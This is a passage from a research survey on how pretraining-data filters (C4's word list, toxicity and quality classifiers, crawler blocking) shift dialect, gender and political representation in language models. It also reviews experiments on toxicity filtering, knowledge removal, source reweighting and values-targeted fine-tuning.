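| Toxicity classifier | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Yi-Lightning |
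| Quality filter | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM, Mamba |
| People help to choose or check the data | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| The developer's own safety policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |
| No method mentioned | Claude, Mixtral, Nova |

Developers have disclosed less about their filters since about 2021. Outsiders can study C4's word list because both the filtered and the unfiltered versions are public. OpenAI described GPT-3's quality filter in enough detail for others to rebuild it. The survey lists GPT-4 among the models with no stated method, but OpenAI's report on it mentions removing erotic text with classifiers and a word list, though in too little detail for others to repeat. Google's report on Gemini refers to "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies" but does not explain the policies. Dolma is an exception. Its developers published their filters and checked how their toxicity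 classifier treated different dialects of English.

The newest models in the survey date from around the end of 2024, so it doesn't cover how developers filter text for today's leading models. Most of the evidence below comes from older, open filters for the same reason.

### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that the word list had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more strongly associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed documents that the researchers read, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about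 same-sex marriage, so the list can also remove text on one or both sides of a political debate.

They then estimated which variety of English each document was in, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census figures on race and ethnicity. The word list removed 42 percent of documents classed as African American Language (AAL) and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English.

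Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same classifier:

| | Before the word list | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents classed as AAL | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |

Documents classed as AAL were thus nearly five times as likely to be removed as the average document. They made up only about 0.11 percent of the corpus before filtering and 0.08 percent after.

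The classifier is often wrong, however. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics read about a thousand of the documents it had picked out and confirmed features of AAL in fewer than half. They agreed with the classifier least when it assigned the highest probabilities, confirming only 23 percent of documents above 0.9, compared with 45 percent of those between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rap artists' names.

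These errors make the true loss uncertain. If half of the AAL labels were right before the word list was applied and 40 percent were right afterwards, the number of real AAL documents would have fallen from about 224,000 to 112,000, a loss of 50 percent. If 40 percent were right before and half afterwards, the loss would be 22 percent. Even that is almost three times the loss for the whole corpus, so the word list probably did remove AAL disproportionately, though 37 percent is a rough figure. A separate check on grammar supports this conclusion. Deas and colleagues found that all 17 features of AAL they looked for, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", became less frequent after filtering.

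Keeping all the removed documents would not give a model a good sample of how Black Americans speak. About 15 percent of the AAL documents in unfiltered C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The readers confirmed that some documents in filtered C4 contained AAL features, but thought 51 percent of these were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the style.

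### Other filters and AAL

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, on web pages that a classifier had labelled as African American Language (AAL) or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL pages. This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4, readers confirmed the fewest documents as AAL in that range. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter, and some filters penalise short pages. The difference may therefore partly reflect how filters treat short lists of rappers rather than how they treat AAL.

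A second test used AAL from known sources. Most of the filters were most likely to keep transcripts of conversation, then tweets, then lyrics. A developer could therefore lose much of the AAL from social media while keeping transcripts, which are scarce online.

Strict selection for educational value has a much larger effect than any of this. FineWeb is a cleaned web crawl, and FineWeb-Edu is the subset that a classifier rated as educational. About 0.03 percent of the documents in FineWeb were classed as AAL, compared with 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, roughly one thirtieth of the share. Some drop is expected because people write few textbooks in AAL, but a developer who trains only on such text will have almost no AAL in the training data.

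### Text about women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the people mentioned in the text, not its authors, in samples averaging 128,000 mentions. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each of their seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
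|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on Reddit-linked pages | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

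The word list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. Much of the difference probably comes from pornography. The most common occupation of the Western women in flagged sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common for Western women in the full sample. Other matches were mistakes, such as "married to", which was among the phrases that most often triggered the list of slurs.

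The filter modelled on Reddit-linked pages removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. It also changes the overall balance far more than the word list does, because it removes so much text. Women received 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering. Based on the table's percentages, the word list would lower that share to 21.2 percent, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7 percent. These figures understate the word list's effect in practice, because the experiment removed single sentences, whereas C4 dropped whole pages.

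The quality filter could not replace a toxicity filter. Its Reddit-based version kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering.

### The 2026 audit of flagged sentences

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, covers transgender people and world regions. The researchers ran four filters over text from Common Crawl and kept 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. Within that set, C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Dolma's classifier flagged similar shares of the two groups of sentences, 20.5 and 23.0 percent respectively.

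These are percentages of the text that at least one filter flagged, not of all the text about each group. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them because of the word list, and 200 about the second, 97 because of the word list. The audit's method would give 77 percent for the first group and 48.5 percent for the second, although the word list removed fewer sentences about the first. The audit is therefore good evidence that the word list is the filter most likely to catch text about transgender people, but weaker evidence that filtering removes more text overall about them than about other groups.

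The most extreme figure is for Central Americans. The word list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences that mentioned them, while none of the other three filters flagged more than 8.1 percent. Every sentence in the set had triggered at least one filter, so the word list had to account for nearly all of these. A general prejudice against Central Americans is therefore not the most likely cause. A batch of near-identical pornographic or escort advertisements that name a nationality would produce the same figure, and would also explain why two of the three separate safety models in the audit flagged over 95 percent of the same sentences. The audit doesn't explain the result or give the number of Central American sentences, so a developer should read the sentences before drawing a conclusion.

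Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters had flagged, most often because the text contained practical information, such as how doctors examine warts, or expressed a political viewpoint. Two people are too few to represent the public, and these two agreed only moderately after correcting for chance. The sample also deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, where mistakes are more likely, so people could choose to keep well below 88.5 percent of all flagged text.

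### Whose writing counts as good

Quality filters compare text with a reference sample rather than looking for offensive words, so what counts as good writing depends on who wrote the sample. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they cover similar subjects across the country, and researchers can look up the wealth and education of each school's area without identifying any student.

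The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. A one-point rise in the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, went with any one of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more of the local adults having a degree
- a doubling of local home values
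- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is small, but they add up. The model predicts a gap of about 12 points (6.9 + 2.4 + 3.0) between two schools of the same size, one in an entirely urban county, where 60 percent of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and the other in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20 percent and $100,000. But all the factors in the model together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

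Newspapers from counties that voted more Democratic also tended to score higher. Those counties are more urban and have more graduates, so the correlation is not evidence that the filter responds to political opinions. It does suggest that a filter with no political criteria could indirectly change the political make-up of the authors whose text is kept.

Subject and style affected the scores more than place did. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which would count against most forum posts. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news outlets, so a high score was not a sign of accuracy.

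In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. One filter was modelled on Reddit-linked pages. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages under that filter would retain 43 percent of game developers' pages and 34 percent of software engineers' pages. Deleting only the lowest-scoring tenth would remove 31 percent of home inspectors' pages and about 25 percent of estate agents' pages. Composers' and sopranos' pages scored well under a filter modelled on Wikipedia, while people who called themselves "mama" or "momma" were among those who lost the most pages.

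Nearly all the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, partly because so many companies' pages are lists of products. The researchers had expected filters to prefer the polished text of organisations. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak. Language detectors, which developers use to keep only English pages, were more likely to remove English-language pages from Asia. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove such a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, often because the page also contained some Chinese or another language.

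None of these studies of text filters measured the writers' ages. The closest evidence Lucy and colleagues cite is that a filter for image-caption pairs excluded data from older women and younger men at higher rates. There is also no direct measurement of political lean before and after any of these filters. The corpora Ceron and colleagues examined leaned the same way despite different filtering, which suggests that the choice among common filters affects political lean less than it affects dialect or subject.

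### Publishers that block crawlers

Some text never reaches a developer's filters because its publisher blocks crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler may collect. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that politically neutral news outlets block OpenAI's crawler far more often than partisan ones do. The study rated about 15,000 websites by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared their links. In September 2022, sites with mixed audiences and sites with one-sided audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler at almost the same rate, 2.6 and 3.0 percent. By 2025, 18.5 percent of the mixed sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7 percent of the one-sided sites, and the pattern was similar for Common Crawl's crawler.

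Over roughly the same period, the political mix of FineWeb changed. One-sided sites supplied 27.7 percent of its tokens in 2020 and 31.0 percent in 2025. The researchers don't claim that blocking caused the change, but a rough calculation shows that it could have. Suppose the other 72.3 percent in 2020 came from mixed sites, and that sites which block crawlers publish as much as those that don't:

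- mixed sites: 72.3 × (1 − 0.185) = 58.9
- one-sided sites: 27.7 × (1 − 0.07) = 25.8
- new share of one-sided sites: 25.8 ÷ (58.9 + 25.8) = 30 percent

That is most of the way to 31.0. Part of the real change may still have other causes, such as one-sided sites publishing more in 2025.

Blocking's effect on the balance between left and right is less certain than the loss of text from the political centre. Strongly Democratic and strongly Republican sites block at nearly the same rate, 7.3 and 7.0 percent, which would leave their balance unchanged. But by the ratings of the website Media Bias/Fact Check, left-leaning news outlets block almost five times as often as right-leaning ones, and strongly right-wing content in FineWeb grew by 29 percent while strongly left-wing content grew by 19 percent. The paper's discussion section has larger growth for left-wing sites (54.6 percent) than for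 right-wing ones (43.5 percent), but these figures don't appear in its results.

Blocking also affects some developers more than others. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but not others, because of licensing deals. A developer without such deals could replace some of the lost text with crawls from before the blocks, but these lack recent news, and the publishers may not want them used. The developer could also give more weight to the neutral outlets that remain.

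### An audit to run before filtering

A developer can check for most of these problems on a sample, before deleting anything from the full corpus.

1. Run the whole sequence of filters in the planned order, since two mild filters may together remove most of one group's text. Save what they remove.
2. Read a few hundred removed documents and count how many are what the filter was meant to catch. For C4's word list, only about a third were largely sexual.
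3. Collect at least 1,000 documents from each group of concern, from sources where the authors are known. These could include school newspapers, transcripts of AAL speakers and blogs by people over 65. With 1,000 documents and a removal rate of 8 percent, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points.
4. For each group, calculate relative loss = share of the group's text removed ÷ share of all text removed. A value of 1 means that the group loses no more than average. For documents classed as AAL in C4, it was nearly 5. Calculate it for tokens as well as documents.
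5. If a classifier supplied the group labels, have people from the group check some labels among both the kept and the removed documents, because the error rates may differ.
6. Compare the shares of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents before and after filtering, and the stances on individual issues.
7. When a group's relative loss is high, find the words, sites or score thresholds responsible and change those first. Deleting "sex" from a word list and leaving explicit pages to a classifier, for example, may recover much of the medical and legal text. Then run the audit again.

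## What filtering and rebalancing do to the trained model

To learn how a filter changes a model, and not just how much text it removes, researchers pretrain one model on the filtered text and another on the original, then compare the two. Most of these experiments concern offensive language or technical knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about political lean and ageism.

### Toxicity filters

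Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made the widest set of comparisons, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in one respect, such as how strictly a filter had removed toxic text. They scored toxicity with Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments. They measured how much toxic text each model produced when prompted and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic text written by others.

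The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on all the data.

| Documents removed | Share of data removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 5% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 14% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 24% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 39% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
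| C4's word list | 21% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |
| The least toxic documents | 8% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model about 5 percent worse at recognising toxicity. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. On one DynaHate set the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, another test, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Fine-tuning did not make up for what the model had missed in pretraining. A company that wants a model to moderate a forum may therefore be better off with less filtering.

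The word list performed worse than the classifier. It removed 21 percent of the data and cut toxic output by 26 percent. The classifier's results at the thresholds on either side suggest that it would have cut toxic output by about 32 percent by removing the same amount. A developer who uses the list therefore loses a disproportionate amount of African American Language (AAL) for a smaller reduction in toxic output.

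Perspective scores determined both which documents were deleted and how the models' output was rated. Some of the improvement may therefore consist of the models avoiding text that Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless text that it misclassifies.

### Quality filters and whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that keeps text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9 percent of C4 improved the model's answers to questions by 2.5 percent on average, even though it left less text for training. Answers improved most on academic and biomedical questions but got worse on questions about books.

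Filtering out low-quality text raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent, depending on the threshold. But removing the highest-quality quarter of the data also raised it, by 10 percent, which is hard to explain if quality is the cause. The choice of baseline may account for part of the increases. The paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, and on one toxicity test they differ (3.4 and 3.9). Measured against the other set, the increases shrink to between 3 and 6 percent. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences this small could be chance, and quality filtering may have little effect on toxicity.

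In another series of experiments, the researchers removed one source or group of sources at a time from the Pile. Without OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, the model produced 5.2 percent less toxic text, but it was 1.5 percent worse at recognising toxicity and 1.4 percent worse at answering questions. Removing a group of sources that included chat logs, emails and Hacker News posts changed almost nothing, but that group made up only about 1 percent of the data, compared with 7 percent for OpenWebText2.

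Longpre and colleagues tested the model trained without OpenWebText2 for toxicity and question answering, but not for political lean. That model is close to what a researcher would need to measure how Reddit's voters influence a model's politics.

### Minority dialects and topics

Some early attempts at detoxification used existing models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2. One was further training on non-toxic comments. The others either steered the model's word choice as it generated text or produced ten answers and kept the least toxic.

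The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = p(s₁, …, sₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity uses the probability the model assigns to the whole passage, adjusted for the passage's length. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, the model got worse at predicting African American Language (AAL) as the steering got stronger. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAL tweets as on White-aligned ones. At the strongest steering setting, it was almost 400 times as high on AAL tweets as on White-aligned ones. The tweets in the two dialects were matched versions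 of each other, so a difference in subject cannot explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. People who don't know AAL often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues cite a similar warning about underrepresented groups from Welbl and colleagues (2021), who also found that using a toxicity classifier reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data did.

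GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its results are weak evidence of how today's chatbots handle AAL. The faulty labels are still a concern because a new filter trained on them will learn the same errors.

### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

If a model needs to have seen toxic text to recognise it, removing that text could make the model harder to correct. To test this, Li and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter OLMo models on clean text from C4, adding 4chan posts for some, and then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan posts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. One set of prompts comes from ToxiGen, which covers 13 demographic groups, and the other from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of unfinished texts that models tend to continue with toxic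 text.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
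| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model, although fine-tuning made only a small difference. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up around 10 to 15 percent of the training data, depending on the correction.

Steering here means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Li and colleagues argue that a model represents a rare concept in directions that overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing it also disturbs them. More examples in the training data give the concept a more distinct direction. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did detect toxicity more accurately in the model trained with 4chan posts.

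Comparing the models under strong steering makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because the steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's. The 4chan model's prediction error rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison uses medium steering for the 4chan model, which gives an error of 2.85. The 4chan model then does better on only one of the two toxicity tests. It scores 8.2 on ToxiGen, still far below the clean model's 19.8, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, slightly above the clean model's 13.3.

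Li and colleagues leave to future work whether their result on toxicity extends to other traits. If it extends to politics, a model trained on plenty of partisan writing would be easier to make even-handed. It would at least have learned the arguments on each side. But a model steered away from the left can end up on the right, whereas a toxicity score has an obvious target of zero.

### Removing a body of knowledge

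Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of the main pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of related biology, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted relearning the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it.

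Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions and was slightly weaker in biology, but no worse in other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

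Toxicity has been harder to remove. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter only halved toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues found that a few examples in the prompt could still draw harmful answers from models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content.

They suggest that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't need such knowledge. Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for why models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. A model that has never seen medical terms can easily tell them from familiar words, but toxic writing mostly uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways.

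### Why political lean may be harder to remove

Political lean resembles toxicity more than medicine in this respect. A filter can identify medical text by words such as "catheter", but an argument about pensions uses ordinary words such as "fair", "family" and "work". Lean can also come from what many articles leave out, and a filter that examines documents one at a time cannot detect an omission repeated across thousands of them. Developers also want a chatbot to keep its knowledge of politics, so that it can still explain a pension reform without favouring one side.

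Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to character traits but did not test this. O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies suggests that they would not, and the toxicity results support this view. Neither team tested political leaning.

Ordinary filters are unlikely to remove the lean by accident, since the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned the same way despite different filtering. A developer could instead try deleting heavily political text from both sides. The result would depend on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 documents lean left and 100 lean right, and that the classifier finds 60 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. After deletion,

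- left-leaning documents: 300 × 0.40 = 120
- right-leaning documents: 100 × 0.25 = 25

Partisan text has fallen by nearly two thirds, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text has risen from 3 to 4.8. These rates are invented, though the classifier used to audit OLMo 3's data also missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones.

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made their filter much less effective. The classifier used on OLMo 3's data mislabelled more than a quarter of the news articles in the auditors' test.

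Deleting political text could also make a model worse at judging it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model with little political training might recognise that a question is political but be unable to tell a left-wing argument from a right-wing one, which it would need to do to present both sides. Such a model would also rely more on web search results. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a relevant passage, so a chatbot could likewise pick up a slant from its search results.

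A narrower filter would remove text that promotes an extreme position and keep text that only discusses it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that makes this distinction for five categories of harm, including "ideological harm". In the web corpora examined, 2.1 to 4.1 percent of pages promoted harm of some kind, while 3.4 to 10.6 percent only discussed it. Filtering by subject would therefore delete more useful text than harmful text. The paper's example of harmful ideological content is a Reddit thread that insults conservatives. A polite article giving only one side of a tax debate would probably pass, so this filter targets partisan abuse rather than political lean.

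### Giving some sources more weight

Instead of deleting text, a developer can change how often the model reads each source. If a group wrote a share s of the corpus and the developer wants it to supply a share t of the training text, each of its documents needs this weight relative to the others:

weight = t(1 − s) ÷ (s(1 − t))

Suppose that people over 65 wrote 5 billion of a corpus's 100 billion tokens, and the developer wants to raise their share from 5 to 20 percent. The weight is 0.20 × 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80), or 4.75. If the budget allows training on 100 billion tokens in total, the model reads

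- older people's text: 20 billion tokens, so each document four times
- everyone else's text: 80 billion of the 95 billion tokens, so 16 percent of it goes unread

Repeating text about older people gives the model no new information about them and makes it more likely to memorise passages. The problem grows quickly for smaller groups, because their text has to be repeated more often. Documents classed as African American Language (AAL) make up only about 0.08 percent of filtered C4, so raising them to 1 percent would mean training on each one more than 12 times. The repeated documents would include song lyrics and companies' imitations of the dialect.

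Repeating a group's text can also teach the model a caricature of that group. Suppose that 3 of the 5 billion tokens by older people come from a single political forum whose members are much angrier than most people their age. Training on all 5 billion tokens four times raises the forum's share of the training text from 3 to 12 percent, while all other older writers together supply only 8 percent. The model would learn more about older people, but it would mostly learn to portray them as angry about politics.

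The developer could train the model on the forum text once and make up the difference by training on the other 2 billion tokens 8.5 times. This would reduce the caricature but increase repetition of the other text.

The weights also depend on accurately estimating who wrote what. If older people had really written 10 percent of this corpus, the same weights would raise their share to about 35 percent. That 5-point error is optimistic, since Cinus and colleagues' age estimates for Reddit communities were off by an average of 14 points.

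Weighting documents by their politics has the same problems. To balance Dolma's documents on "liberal society", the issue that includes gay rights, a developer would have to weight each opposing document about seven times as heavily as a supporting one. That would amplify thoughtful religious essays and abuse of gay people equally, unless another filter removed the abuse. On climate change, balancing the two sides would mean giving more weight to false claims.

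The effect on the model is also hard to predict from the weights given to each source. In Li and colleagues' experiment, raising 4chan's share of the training text from zero to 10 percent increased toxicity on ToxiGen by only about a fifth before any correction. A developer would have to train small models with several different source weights and test each one.

### Adding new text

Adding new writing by the missing group avoids repeating the same text. In the example, the developer would need another 15 billion tokens by people over 65. Possible sources include interviews, local newspapers and the blogs against ageism that web crawlers tend to miss. The sources should be varied, because 15 billion tokens from one more political forum would make the caricature worse.

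Archives contain a lot of text, but pretraining on old text can make a model worse at newer tasks. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013 to 2022 and tested them on tasks from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points, on average, for each year between the pretraining text and the test. Fine-tuning on text from the same period as the test did not remove this effect. An archive from the 1990s would also contain the views of an earlier generation of older people, rather than today's.

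A developer could instead have a model write the missing text. But models often produce stereotypes when asked to answer as an old person, so this text might add the bias that the developer wants to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also had poor results with machine-written documents, which they used for another purpose. They had a model rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping to further reduce their filtered models' knowledge of biological weapons. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores on the subject instead. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about biology from the text to guess the answers.

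### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep all the text and label it by toxicity. Li and colleagues tested two versions of this method, which another team had devised. One adds a toxicity score to each text in the corpus, and the other begins each text with a sentence that labels it as toxic or non-toxic. After training, the tester starts each prompt with the label for non-toxic text.

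On ToxiGen, models trained with the numerical label scored 22.0 and those trained with the sentence scored 19.0, compared with 41.4 for ordinary training on clean text. Both results were far better than those from supervised fine-tuning or DPO on the same clean text. On RealToxicityPrompts the improvement was small, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. The labels also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the error from 2.60 to 2.71 and 2.73.

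For political lean, the labels could name a document's source, its date or the side it takes. A model trained on articles labelled "opinion column, left-leaning magazine" could learn to associate their views with that kind of magazine rather than with people in general. Labels for source and date are easy to add and usually accurate, while labels for lean would repeat the classifier's mistakes. It is also less clear which label to use when prompting the trained model. "Non-toxic" describes the answers a developer wants, but "neutral" would mostly describe recipes, product pages and other text with no politics in it, so a model prompted with that label might avoid a political question instead of answering it fairly.

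## Fine-tuning on written examples

A developer can try to reduce an existing model's bias without changing the corpus by fine-tuning the model on questions paired with good answers. Even a hundred examples can visibly change a model's political answers, but the change is hard to control. It may spread to subjects the developer wanted to leave alone, or appear only on questions like those in the training set.

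### Building a training set

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) developed an early template at OpenAI, which they described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive categories, such as health, injustice and politics, and wrote down how the model should behave in each. Their position on politics was "nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law". They then wrote questions, and a professional writer drafted answers that followed these positions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers, tested it, and added examples where it had done badly.

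The set had only 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as science and government policy, and ten targeted areas where the model was weak. One of the ten was about what makes a person beautiful, and its answer was that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

A developer concerned about ageism could start from a position such as "don't guess what people can do from their age, but take age into account when it matters". Two invented questions show why the set needs both halves of that sentence:

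- "My mother is 71 and wants to learn programming. Where should she start?" The answer should suggest a first course that suits what she wants to make, as it would for anyone else.
- "My mother is 71. Which vaccines should she ask her doctor about?" The answer should depend on her age, because official vaccine schedules do.

If every example were of the first kind, the model could learn to ignore age altogether.

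Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to lower this quantity:

loss = −0.1 × Σ log p(question tokens) − Σ log p(answer tokens)

Here p is a token's probability, as in pretraining, and 0.1 is the weight Solaiman and Dennison gave to the questions. A token in an answer counts ten times as much as a token in a question, so the model mainly learns what to write in reply. They trained on the 80 examples twice in batches of four, so they updated the largest model's weights only 40 times.

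Many developers now have a language model draft the answers, which is cheaper but can pass on that model's own faults. Deleting the bad drafts may not prevent this. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the confusion, while dropping the prompts did not. They didn't test political lean, but if a drafting model leans left, deleting its openly partisan answers may not keep that lean out of the new model.

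### What 80 examples changed

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written positions, without knowing which model had produced it. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher in every category, and their ratings rose with model size. The largest model had the highest average toxicity before fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards.

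Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match in the training set, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the examples bring out what the model had already learned from similar text in pretraining. If so, the method will work less well for viewpoints that are rare in the pretraining data, such as those of the older bloggers whom web crawlers tend to miss.

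The 80 examples may have raised the ratings partly by teaching GPT-3 to answer questions in a measured tone, regardless of the values they expressed. GPT-3 was a base model, and base models often answer questions badly. Solaiman and Dennison trained control copies on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia, but these were not questions and answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the format and tone from the effect of the values. A better control would use equally good answers that take no position on anything sensitive.

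The fine-tuned models also had new biases. Solaiman and Dennison looked at the words each model most typically used to describe different groups. For women, "independent" replaced words about motherhood and anatomy, but "tomboy" appeared too. For Jewish people, "intelligence", a flattering stereotype, replaced insults and references to genocide. Some of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism. They listed age as a sensitive trait but ran the word test only for gender, religion and race, so their results don't show whether the models were ageist.

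### How far political lean moves

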